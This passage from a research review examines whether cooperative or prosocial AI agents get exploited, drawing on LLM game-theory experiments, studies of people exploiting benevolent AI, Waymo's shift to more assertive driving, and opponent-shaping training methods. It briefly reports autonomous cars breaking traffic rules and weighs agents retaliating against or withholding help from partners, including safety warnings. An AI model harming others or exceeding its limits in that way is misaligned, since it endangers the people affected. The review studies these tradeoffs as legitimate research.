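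The simulation also implies a commercial risk for developers. A developer may be willing to accept a lower return from a prosocial agent, but its users may not be, and they could switch to other agents. The model omits brand loyalty and switching costs, both of which would slow that shift, and its results are sensitive to how strongly payoffs influence imitation.

### One generous model at a table of six

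In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the models chose each move themselves. Six players started with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, or 20 per player, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p. The agents read that the pool was a "climate account" and that the group "must" reach the target, but the prompt gave them no quantity to maximise. Any generosity therefore came from general training and the wording of the game.

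In one design, a single model played with five scripted partners that never contributed. One player can give at most 40 units, so the group could not reach the target. These are the average amounts that each model gave over 50 games, with p ranging from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Model | Units given | Given after the history showed that the target was out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
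| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 |

Each unit the model gave reduced its own payoff by 1 − p units on average and did not benefit its partners, so this was not exploitation. The early contributions may have been a reasonable way to test whether the others would join in. The late ones from Qwen and Grok were a waste whatever the models predicted about their partners.

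The researchers then tested every pair of models in six-player groups, varying how many players each model controlled. They ran ten games of each combination at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Grok contributed the most and earned less than every model it was paired with. Its lower earnings follow from the rules and do not by themselves show exploitation. All six players face the same pool and risk, so if the group reaches the target, a player that contributed 10 units more than another keeps 10 units less.

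The other models' responses to Grok are better evidence. A single GPT-5.6 Luna agent among five Grok agents gave 10.5 units, about half its usual contribution. Claude and Gemini also gave less than an equal share, mainly because they stopped once the pool was full. All three kept more because Grok was generous, but the generous agents were the majority in these groups. The other models' contributions fell as the number of Grok agents rose, so one Grok agent presumably had less effect than five.

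A single Grok agent made a large difference to five Qwen agents. Qwen typically gave 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. Groups of six Qwen agents therefore almost never reached the target, but replacing one of them with Grok allowed the group to succeed in most games. If the five Qwen agents give 18 units each, the sixth agent must give 30. The table shows what that would mean for both sides:

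| Chance of catastrophe | Sixth agent gives 30 | Sixth agent gives nothing | Each Qwen agent, target reached | Each Qwen agent, target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 36 | 22 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 22 | 2.2 |

At low and moderate risk, the sixth agent would do better to give nothing, and the Qwen agents gain from its contribution, so this is exploitation. At high risk, even a selfish agent should give the 30 units, and the game resembles Chicken. The sixth agent still ends up with less than half of what each neighbour keeps, but it loses nothing relative to a baseline agent. However, Grok did not respond consistently to these differences. In games among its own copies, it gave more as the risk rose in some tests but not in others.

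Huynh and colleagues also used their measured payoffs in an imitation model. When the whole population was one table of six, imitation favoured Qwen, which gave least relative to its tablemates. At p = 0.9, groups selected by imitation reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups picked at random. When 30 agents mixed at random between tables, imitation at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which gave almost exactly an equal share.

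A larger population favours the more cooperative model here, whereas larger groups favoured selfishness in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. The two studies varied different things. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and changed how many agents played each game, while Huynh and colleagues kept six agents at each table and changed the size of the population. In a population of six, anything an agent gives its tablemates goes to every rival it could be compared with. In a larger population, most of its rivals are at other tables and receive nothing from it.

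### Defectors profit from an older model

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) reports each model's own payoff, so it comes closer to testing exploitation. The researchers told six models to maximise their own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. In single-round games, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its Prisoner's Dilemma games and contributed about a fifth of the time in a three-player public-goods game.

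| Game | GPT-4o | The other five | If everyone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.722 | 1.056 to 1.278 | 1 |
| Public goods | 0.931 | 1.029 to 1.040 | 1 |

These are averages over all match-ups, including games between copies of the same model. GPT-4o earned less than it would have by always defecting, and the other models earned more than they would have if it had. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gets 3 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector. If GPT-4o cooperates half the time, a defector that meets it in one of six match-ups should average about 1.167, which is exactly what GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model without reasoning earned. Each match-up had only three repeats, so small differences between the newer models mean little.

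The newer models took advantage of GPT-4o, but it probably wasn't cooperating out of concern for them. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it recognised that one move was better whatever the other player did, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". None of its explanations in these games appealed to trust or the common good. It also had the lowest score in the Stag Hunt, 3.250 compared with 3.417 to 4.306 for the others, although cooperating there can serve an agent's own interest. Poor play therefore explains its losses better than prosociality does. The results still show how much an agent loses by cooperating half the time against current models, whatever its reason.

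The researchers then changed the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some versions, agents played repeatedly, either with one partner or with changing partners whose past moves they could see. In others, they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public, or sign a contract that attached payments to particular moves.

| Version | GPT-4o | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.72 | 1.17 |
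| Repeated with one partner | 1.75 | 1.77 |
| Changing partners with visible records | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| Mediator | 1.31 | 1.94 |
| Contract | 1.61 | 1.89 |

GPT-4o almost caught up when the same partners met repeatedly, and it did better than the others when agents had visible records. It stayed well behind with a mediator, partly because it often failed to delegate, which limited how much it could benefit from a rule that rewards cooperation.

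### Retaliation and persuasion

Repeated play protects some cooperative models less than others. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. After each of five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost some. The OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and later GPT-4o mini, cooperated persistently, a trait the researchers call "catastrophic in hostile environments". They describe Google's Gemini models as exploiting cooperative opponents. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated the OpenAI model and all but one of its other rivals.

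The expected length of a match greatly affects whether cooperation is sensible. The tournaments used three different chances of a match ending after each round. Ignoring a cap of 30 rounds, a player facing tit for tat can expect these totals:

| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

In the shortest matches, defecting scores higher than cooperating even against an opponent that retaliates, because the match will probably end before the opponent can retaliate. A model that kept cooperating in these matches would not be following its instruction to maximise its score.

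The loss may also have been smaller than elimination suggests, because the update rule squared each strategy's score relative to the average. A strategy with two copies that scored 30% below average in each phase would have one copy after the first phase and none after the second. The OpenAI model was also not surrounded only by defectors, since several of the hand-written strategies were versions of tit for tat.

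Claude 3 Haiku, which joined the final tournament, was more cooperative than the OpenAI model but beat it head to head. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as a forgiving reciprocator that would resume cooperating after either side defected. How often a model cooperates is therefore a poor guide to how easily others can exploit it. amTFT's results in Coins suggested the same, since it cooperated readily but lost little to a permanent defector.

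A lone cooperator that can talk could also try to persuade the incumbents to change. The Concordia contest tested this kind of skill in simulated conversations about topics such as haggling and collective action by workers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes scenarios in which the agent under test is in the minority, as in Melting Pot's visitor mode. Contestants supplied only the code around a language model, so a team could not win simply by using a stronger model.

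Smith and colleagues' ideal measure is the proportion of agents that end up cooperating with one another, not what the tested agent earns. They also designed the scenarios so that an agent succeeds only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. This excludes the hardest case for a lone cooperator, in which nothing it does will persuade the others to cooperate. Entrants had moderate success in negotiation but struggled with persuasion and norm enforcement, both of which a cooperator among selfish incumbents would need.

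Instructing agents to be altruistic can harm them even when no agent in the group is selfish. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a shared fishery and told them to begin with altruistic or selfish norms. Each agent had to eat a fixed amount every round. When fish were plentiful, groups of smaller models that all began as altruists sometimes caught so little that agents starved. The researchers also tested mixed groups, but they reported only each group's survival time and fishing efficiency, which cannot show which agents were exploited.

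### What a prompted agent can stand in for

Incumbents respond to what an agent does and usually cannot see whether its behaviour came from a prompt or from training. Researchers can therefore study how incumbents treat restraint by prompting an agent, which is easier than retraining one, as long as the two behave alike. They could use the programs that Willis and colleagues collected. A researcher could place one Collective program among Selfish ones, replace it with another Selfish program, and record each agent's payoff both times. The code is public, so the main work would be reporting the results by type.

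Prompted behaviour is much less useful for predicting what the retrained agent will do. The same wording had different effects on different models. In the public-goods game, Gemini's Collective programs cooperated 39% of the time across all the histories the researchers tried, compared with 67% for GPT's and 68% for Claude's. An agent trained on other agents' rewards might be more or less generous than any of these.

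Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also remove behaviour that looks prosocial. Huynh and colleagues included a version of their game with no risk of catastrophe, in which contributing lowers the giver's payoff and helps nobody. They compared a neutral prompt with the same prompt plus a statement that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

| Units given at zero risk | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen | Grok |
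|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| Neutral wording with the goal stated | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |

Claude and Gemini had apparently been following a default that they dropped once they had a clear goal. Grok's default hardly changed. An agent that gives weight to others' rewards has no reason to contribute when nobody benefits, so we would not expect either pattern from it. The zero-risk game could therefore help a developer test whether retraining has given an agent concern for others or only a habit of contributing.

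Fine-tuning can also aim for cooperation that is more selective than habitual giving. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) aims to train agents that achieve high group welfare but stop cooperating when there is evidence that a partner is uncooperative.

Comparing models from different companies is an even weaker substitute for testing a retrofit because, as GPT-4o's losses illustrate, the models differ in skill and age as well as in how much they cooperate. A fairer test would fine-tune a copy of one model, then put the original and the copy in turn in the same seat, with the same incumbents and the same prompt.

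## People facing cooperative machines and consistent contributors

A deployed agent will often share its environment with people, who sometimes cooperate even when it leaves them worse off. In games played only once, people were more likely to exploit a cooperative machine than a cooperative person. In repeated group games, a person who always contributed led the others to contribute more and recovered at least part of the cost.

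### Distrust or exploitation

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants played a game once, against either another person or an AI agent, for a bonus of up to $2. They might cooperate less with the AI because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and are willing to take advantage of it. To tell these motives apart, the researchers also asked participants to predict the other player's choice.

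The Trust game separates the motives most clearly. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or cooperate. If the first player cooperates, the second chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first with nothing. The second player knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't explain taking the 100.

| Game | Participants | Expected a person / the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person / the AI |
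|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 403 in both roles | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person in every game. Chicken is a further test of distrust, because the best reply to a defector there is to cooperate, so people who distrusted the AI should have cooperated with it more. The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat a machine. A player who defects against a cooperator in that game finishes ahead of them but earns 50 points less than by cooperating, and few people did this.

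The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In those two games the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and the results would have been borderline under two-sided tests. When the researchers repeated the Trust game with 422 people and Chicken with 214, describing the AI differently, people still exploited it in the Trust game but cooperated more than before in Chicken.

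The last experiment, with 326 people, used a new game in which the second player could gain nothing by cooperating and risked losing everything. If the second player cooperated anyway, the first player could share the reward equally or take it all. When the second player was a person, 43% shared, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who took everything felt less guilty if they had taken it from an AI.

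The researchers set the AI in these experiments to cooperate as often as people had in the same role, so it was not unusually generous. Even so, cooperating as first player in the Trust game was a bad choice for it. With 34% of people cooperating in return, it would average about 24 points, less than the 30 it could get by ending the game. The people it met would average about 90 instead of 30, so this is exploitation. A person who made the same choice as the AI would average about 53.

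The result may not hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) gave the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma to 600 people in Japan, for similar stakes, and compared them with the American participants from 2021. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with the AI and 66% with a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 42% cooperated with the AI and 41% with a person. An AI that cooperated first in the Trust game in Japan would therefore average about 39 points, more than it would get by ending the game.

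The gap between cooperation with people and cooperation with AI was clearly smaller in Japan than in the United States. The researchers describe algorithm exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data don't establish that. With both games pooled, the odds that a Japanese participant cooperated with the AI were 0.72 times the odds with a person (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.22), which is consistent with no difference or a substantial one. Guilt may partly explain the smaller gap in Japan. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans at 0.7.

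People also don't always choose what earns them the most. A third of the American second players gave up 30 points to reward a machine, although they had nothing to gain by it. Agents trained only on their own reward would presumably learn to take the 100 points every time, so a lone cooperator could do worse among them than among people.

### One person who always contributes

An agent in a repeated game can influence what others do later. But Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, review several early experiments with pairs in which people exploited a partner who always cooperated, especially once they realised that the partner would never retaliate. They argue that larger groups are different, because members can take one person's steady contributions as a sign that cooperation is normal in the group.

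They tested this in four studies of four-person groups. In Studies 3 and 4, each person received 60 units per round and either kept them all or contributed them all. Each contribution gave every member, including the contributor, 40 units, so the contributor lost 20. Study 1 used the same proportions, while Study 2 let people contribute part of their allowance.

| Study | Participants | Others' contributions, with / without a consistent contributor | Contributor's payoff / average payoff in groups without one |
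|---|---|---|---|
| 1, six rounds | 80 | 1.96 / 1.34 of the last 4 rounds | $7.45 / $5.93 |
| 2, ten rounds | 108 | 3.34 / 1.62 of the last 6 | 1,683 / 1,085 |
| 3, twenty rounds | 48 | 9.50 / 6.95 of the last 16 | 2,315 / 2,195 |
| 4, twenty rounds, "secretary" | 69 in all | 9.73 / 4.00 of the last 16 | 2,312 / 1,806 |
| 4, twenty rounds, "PhD student" | | 12.33 / 4.00 of the last 16 | 2,633 / 1,806 |

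The stakes were cash in Study 1, course credit in Study 2 and tickets for cash prizes in Studies 3 and 4. The first two studies reanalysed other researchers' data, in which some people happened to contribute every time. Those data can't establish causation, since a person may keep contributing because the others do. In Studies 3 and 4, the researchers planted a confederate who always contributed. In Study 4, they introduced the confederate to the group as either a part-time secretary or a PhD student, and found the effect in both cases.

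The published comparisons probably overstate the effect. In Study 3, the researchers dropped a control group because one member had contributed in each of the first 18 rounds. In Study 4, natural consistent contributors emerged in five of the nine control groups, and the researchers analysed those groups separately. These exclusions left the least cooperative control groups for comparison and undid the random assignment. With all the control groups included, the averages are about 8.3 rounds without a confederate and 9.5 with one in Study 3, and about 8.9 and 11.1 in Study 4. The effect is still positive in both studies but noticeably smaller.

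The contributor's payoff advantage also shrinks. By a rough estimate, participants in the full set of control groups earned about 2,300 units on average in both studies, close to what the confederate earned in Study 3 and as the "secretary" in Study 4. The confederate earned more as the "PhD student".

Ordinary participants contributed about half the time, though, so their earnings aren't a selfish baseline. Contributing in all 20 rounds costs 400 units if the others don't change how often they contribute, and ten extra contributions from them would repay that. In Study 3, if groupmates had contributed as often as the control participants did, someone who never contributed would have earned between about 2,400 and 2,550 units, depending on whether the dropped group is included. The consistent contributor earned 2,315 and the three others about 2,760 each. So the contributor may have been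 slightly exploited, but it recovered between two fifths and four fifths of its cost. It may have recovered more, since people might contribute less beside someone who never does.

### What repetition and visibility add

People in a single-round game cannot react to a cooperator's example. In Study 3, participants kept reacting until near the end, even though everyone knew which round would be last. Over the final five rounds, people grouped with the confederate contributed 65% of the time, compared with 36% in the control groups.

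Participants in Studies 1, 3 and 4 could see which group member had contributed, though not who that person was. In Study 2 they saw only the group's total. Groups with a consistent contributor still contributed more often in Study 2, but they gave larger amounts only when each unit returned 0.75 units to every member, not 0.30. People may therefore respond to evidence that someone is contributing even when they cannot tell who it is. They may also not notice the contributor's influence. In Study 4, everyone grouped with the "secretary" ranked that person as the least influential member.

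Weber and Murnighan attribute the effect to norms. In Study 4, people in groups with a confederate were more likely to agree that contributing was the right thing to do. But the researchers asked them only after the game, so they could have been justifying what they had already done.

These participants also believed that the consistent contributor was a person. Karpus and colleagues review earlier repeated games in which algorithms could induce people to cooperate, but cooperation collapsed once people knew they were dealing with a machine. They also cite group experiments in which a few bots helped people cooperate with one another. A contributor known to be a machine might therefore have some influence, but probably less than a human would.

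Trained agents may not respond to norms. A self-interested agent that had fully learned the 20-round game would contribute nothing in the last round, whatever its groupmates had done. In the teacher experiments, the learning agent paired with an unconditional cooperator came to take every coin.

### Pedestrians and cautious cars

Self-driving cars are deployed agents whose developers have restricted them from harming others. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) treats a crossing without traffic signals as a game of Chicken. A pedestrian who steps out saves time if the driver stops but risks serious injury if the driver doesn't. Pedestrians have a reason to wait for a human driver, who may be distracted or reckless, but they can step out in front of an autonomous car with little fear of being hit because it is designed to avoid risk. According to UC Santa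 Cruz, his university, Millard-Ball also concludes that the resulting delays could discourage people from adopting autonomous cars.

The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the argument depends on whether pedestrians can recognise a self-driving car. Suppose human drivers fail to stop 4% of the time, self-driving cars always stop, and a pedestrian will accept a 1% risk. If the cars all look alike, the pedestrian won't step out until more than three quarters of them are self-driving. If self-driving cars are easy to recognise, the pedestrian can step out in front of the first one.

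The car then loses time and pedestrians gain it, which meets the definition of exploitation. But pedestrians often have the legal right of way at a crossing, in which case a car that yields loses only time it was not entitled to. Millard-Ball suggests that cautious cars could help cities shift towards neighbourhoods designed for walking.

Drivers could exploit the same caution in autonomous cars. Ophelia Deroy, senior author on the 2021 experiments, warns in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that these cars will cause traffic jams if nobody lets them merge.

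### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since made its cars less deferential. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, who said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". For example, he said a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a human driver would.

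Observers have reported other changes. In an interview for NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said Waymo's cars used to let the other driver go first whenever two cars reached a four-way stop together. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go first. People have also seen the cars change lanes without signalling and accelerate as soon as a pedestrian has cleared the front of the car, and police stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Waymo says it designs the cars to respect the rules of the road, so some of this behaviour may be unintended.

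Ludwick told Bindley that the change was necessary to expand the service on San Francisco's busy streets, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. David Margines, another Waymo product director, said in SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) that assertive cars are more predictable to other drivers and get passengers to their destinations sooner. Neither mentions other road users taking advantage of the cars, so their statements do not document exploitation as a reason for the change. Bindley does compare the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but the comparison is her own.

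Exploitation may still have been part of the problem. When a Waymo always yielded at a four-way stop, the other driver gained a few seconds while the Waymo waited. But many of the delays benefited nobody. One passenger told Bindley that her Waymo had waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. That is closer to failed coordination than to exploitation, because the car's cautious driving didn't fit the way other people use the road.

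People sometimes take advantage of the cars' restraint on purpose. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco for six minutes with three passengers inside. The car drove off only when he stepped away. This was harassment rather than competition for road space, and the newer driving style didn't prevent it.

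Crash reports also show some of the downsides of caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, including six in which the Waymo was yielding. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. The drivers who hit them gained nothing, so these crashes are not evidence of exploitation either.

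None of these reports compares cautious and assertive cars under the same conditions. Waymo's software, service area and traffic all changed over the same period, and the reports don't measure how much time other road users gained when a car yielded. A fairer test would run cautious and assertive versions of the software on the same routes at the same times of day, and record delays to the cars and the traffic around them.

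## Changes that could protect a retrofitted agent

Most developers of a prosocial agent can change their own agent but not the agents it meets, just as Waymo could make its cars more assertive but couldn't change how other people drove. Some developers also run many copies of the agent or set the rules under which agents meet, which makes other protections possible.

### Shaping what a partner learns

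A developer who controls one agent can train it to influence what the other agents learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), assumes that the agent's partner is about to take a small learning step towards higher reward for itself, and adjusts the agent's behaviour so that this step also benefits the agent. LOLA must therefore know or estimate how the partner learns.

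Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, avoid this requirement by rewarding the agent for reciprocity. Their agent, the Reciprocator, keeps a balance of how much its partner has helped or hurt it:

new balance = old balance + (partner's influence on the agent) − (agent's influence on the partner).

At each step it receives an extra reward on top of its ordinary one:

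extra reward = old balance × (agent's influence on the partner).

An action's influence is how much it changes the other side's expected return, compared with what the acting agent usually does. Suppose a partner in Coins usually takes half the Reciprocator's coins, and each one it takes costs the Reciprocator 2 points. The expected cost is 1 point per coin, so taking a coin has an influence of −1, and the balance falls from 0 to −1. If the Reciprocator then lowers its partner's expected return by 1, it earns an extra reward of −1 × −1 = 1 and the balance returns to zero. If it raises its partner's expected return by 1 instead, it loses a point.

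In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhou and colleagues paired several kinds of agents with a naive learner, which simply pursues its own reward. Mutual cooperation scores about −1 and mutual defection about −2.

| Agent paired with a naive learner | Its own score | The naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS) | −0.65 | −1.88 |
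| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator scored much higher than a naive learner in its place, and its partner also scored much higher. MFOS, which learns over thousands of training runs how to steer its partner, scored highest, but its partner scored almost as low as it would under mutual defection. A developer who wants a safer agent should therefore check the partner's score as well as the agent's.

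In Coins, the Reciprocator led a naive learner to collect more of its own coins, and both earned positive rewards. These experiments had only two agents, and each could see the other's actions and rewards.

A partner that keeps learning for longer may find weaknesses that a shaping method did not account for. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Best Response Shaping*, using agents trained to play Coins by POLA, a successor to LOLA. They used a search program to approximate the best response to these agents, and the program earned more by exploiting them than it would have by cooperating fully. The researchers then trained a new agent against a "detective", a network that learns to play the best response to the agent's current policy. The search program cooperated fully with this new agent.

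This training can make an agent less cooperative. An agent that practises only against rational opponents may learn that they tolerate some bad behaviour, and exploit that tolerance. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore also trained their agent against copies of itself.

### How much reciprocity is enough

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive a simple threshold for a repeated game in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects, and let r = p − q. Each time the partner cooperates once more, it pays c and gets back b × r on average. A partner that learns from its own reward therefore cooperates more only if

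r > c/b.

If b is 2 and c is 1, r must exceed 0.5:

| The agent's behaviour | p | q | r | A selfish learner comes to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 0 | Less |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | Less |
| Reciprocates weakly | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Less |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | More |

A selfish learner has no more reason to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator than with an unconditional defector. An agent can forgive some defections and stay above the threshold, but the weak reciprocator in the table forgives too many.

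An incumbent has much less incentive to cooperate if it can't treat its partners differently. Suppose it plays with seven others, only one of which reciprocates, and must choose a single rate of cooperation for all of them. Cooperating more lowers its payoff by c with each of the seven and raises it by b with only one, so the incumbent gains only if b is more than seven times c.

### Shaping fails when incumbents are frozen

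An agent can't shape incumbents that have stopped learning, and an extra reward for reciprocity can't raise the agent's return above that of a best response.

The Reciprocator's formula suggests that the extra reward would fade against a frozen incumbent that takes every coin. Taking a coin is what that incumbent usually does, so its measured influence is zero. The agent is then left with its original objective and, if that was prosocial, is as exposed as it would have been without the extra reward. If the incumbent takes coins at random, its influence keeps changing, and the agent may go on punishing and rewarding it to no effect.

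Zhou and colleagues observed a related problem when the Reciprocator's partner was still learning. Once the partner cooperated predictably, the Reciprocator's extra reward shrank and the Reciprocator began to defect. The partner then defected more, which restored the extra reward. Cooperation eventually returned, and the cycle repeated.

### May a harmless agent retaliate?

Opponent shaping usually works by making a partner worse off when it behaves badly. This may conflict with training an agent never to harm others, depending on how the agent retaliates.

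The Reciprocator's reward does not distinguish between injuring a partner and withholding a favour. If one agent stops giving its partner the usual 3 units, and another takes 3 units from a partner it usually leaves alone, both actions have an influence of −3 and earn the same extra reward. A developer who wants to allow withholding but not injury needs a separate limit, such as a rule that the agent must never leave its partner worse off than if the agent were absent.

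Under this limit, the agent could retaliate in Wolfe and Plotkin's game, where defecting only means not giving, but not in Coins, where the same problem rules out amTFT. In the orchard, almost its only way to retaliate would be to give up its own restraint, which would damage the trees for everyone.

The limit is also too weak in some cases. An agent that stopped passing safety warnings to an uncooperative neighbour would only be withholding a favour, but few developers would want that.

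### Several cooperators at once

A developer who can change several agents can have them protect one another. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), agents learn to mix one another's losses into their own objectives. Each agent starts with an objective based almost entirely on its own loss and adjusts the mixture if losses rise.

Gemp and colleagues prove a result about D3C agents that share a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with defectors. Each of n agents chooses separately how much to cooperate with each of the others. If they all defect, each has a loss of n − 1. If m agents always defect and the rest use D3C, each D3C agent has a loss of

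m + (n − m − 1)²/(n − m).

With four agents, the formula gives the middle column below. The defectors' losses follow from the same loss functions. Lower figures are better.

| D3C agents | Loss of each D3C agent | Loss of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 2.25 | – |

According to the proposition, D3C agents end up with a strictly lower loss than defectors if there are at least two D3C agents. A single D3C agent has nobody to cooperate with, so it defects against everyone and neither gains nor loses. This is still better than the lone contributor's result in the public-goods game.

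The D3C agents do well because they cooperate only with one another. If two of the four had to treat everyone alike and chose the same moderate level of cooperation they use with each other in the table, each would have a loss of 3.5, and each defector a loss of 2.5. Without the ability to exclude defectors, they would therefore be exploited instead of gaining from cooperation. In an orchard or a polluted river, where everyone shares the benefits, agents usually can't exclude anyone.

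In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) asked how many opponent-aware learners it takes to change a large population. They simulated 200,000 agents, some using LOLA and the rest naive learning, and paired them at random for single-round games. In a Stag Hunt that paid 1.8 for a joint hunt and 1 for hunting hare, LOLA agents had to make up more than 86% of the population to get everyone to hunt stag. When a joint hunt paid 2, the required share fell to zero.

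The payoffs explain why the threshold changes so much. With a payoff of 1.8, hunting stag is worthwhile if partners hunt stag at least 56% of the time (1/1.8). With a payoff of 2, the threshold is 50%, roughly where the agents started. The 86% is therefore specific to this set-up. A single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has no such threshold, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do.

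A smaller number can be enough if the task has a threshold. In the seven-agent Clean Up game studied by Willis and colleagues, at least two agents had to clean at the same time to reduce pollution. The group's total return jumped when a second cooperator joined the first.

### One update can change thousands of copies

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a single update can change them all. Whether an updated copy is alone then depends on the company's share of the population and on how often its copies meet.

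The eight-agent public-goods game illustrates this. Each contribution costs the contributor 0.625 after its own share of the pot and gives every other agent 0.375. Suppose groups form at random and a share f of all agents receives an update that makes them contribute. An updated agent meets 7f other contributors on average, so it earns

−0.625 + (0.375 × 7f).

| Share of agents updated | Average for an updated agent | Average for any other agent |
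|---|---|---|
| Almost none | −0.63 | 0.00 |
| 10% | −0.36 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.31 |

Once the company's share passes about 24%, its agents earn more than they did when nobody contributed, though still less than other companies' agents. But a company that tests the update on only one copy would see a loss of 0.625, even if updating all its copies would produce a gain.

These figures assume that groups form at random. If the copies work in separate markets and never meet, each is alone, no matter how many copies exist. A much smaller share of the population is enough to protect them if they work mainly with one another, as with clusters of cooperators in evolutionary game theory.

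Having many similar agents may also be risky. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When all of them learned at the same speed, they ended up defecting. When their speeds varied, they settled on a generous form of tit for tat, and the group earned nearly the best possible return. The slower learners kept reciprocating while the faster ones stopped, which later gave the faster ones a reason to cooperate.

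Copies of one model could resemble the population with equal speeds, although Wolfe and Plotkin did not study deployed models. But adding a little noise to the learning process also led a population with equal speeds to cooperate.

Their results also suggest that a retrofit could damage existing cooperation. In the generous tit-for-tat population, r is exactly at the threshold c/b, so making even one agent more forgiving can destabilise it. When the researchers randomly disturbed such populations, those with equal learning speeds never recovered and those with varied speeds always did, in 500 simulations of each type. Before making an agent more forgiving, a developer should therefore find out whether the incumbents cooperate because that agent retaliates.

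### Changing how agents meet

Whoever runs the platform can protect cooperative agents without retraining them, for example by letting agents choose their partners. Bouteiller and colleagues paired agents at random, but note that partner selection could lead to different outcomes and cite work by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi on partner selection and the emergence of cooperation. But partner choice can also help selfish agents find others to exploit, as it did in simulations by Tennant and colleagues. A cooperator also needs to be able to refuse partners and to know how they have behaved. Visible records of past moves helped GPT-4o in *CoopEval*.

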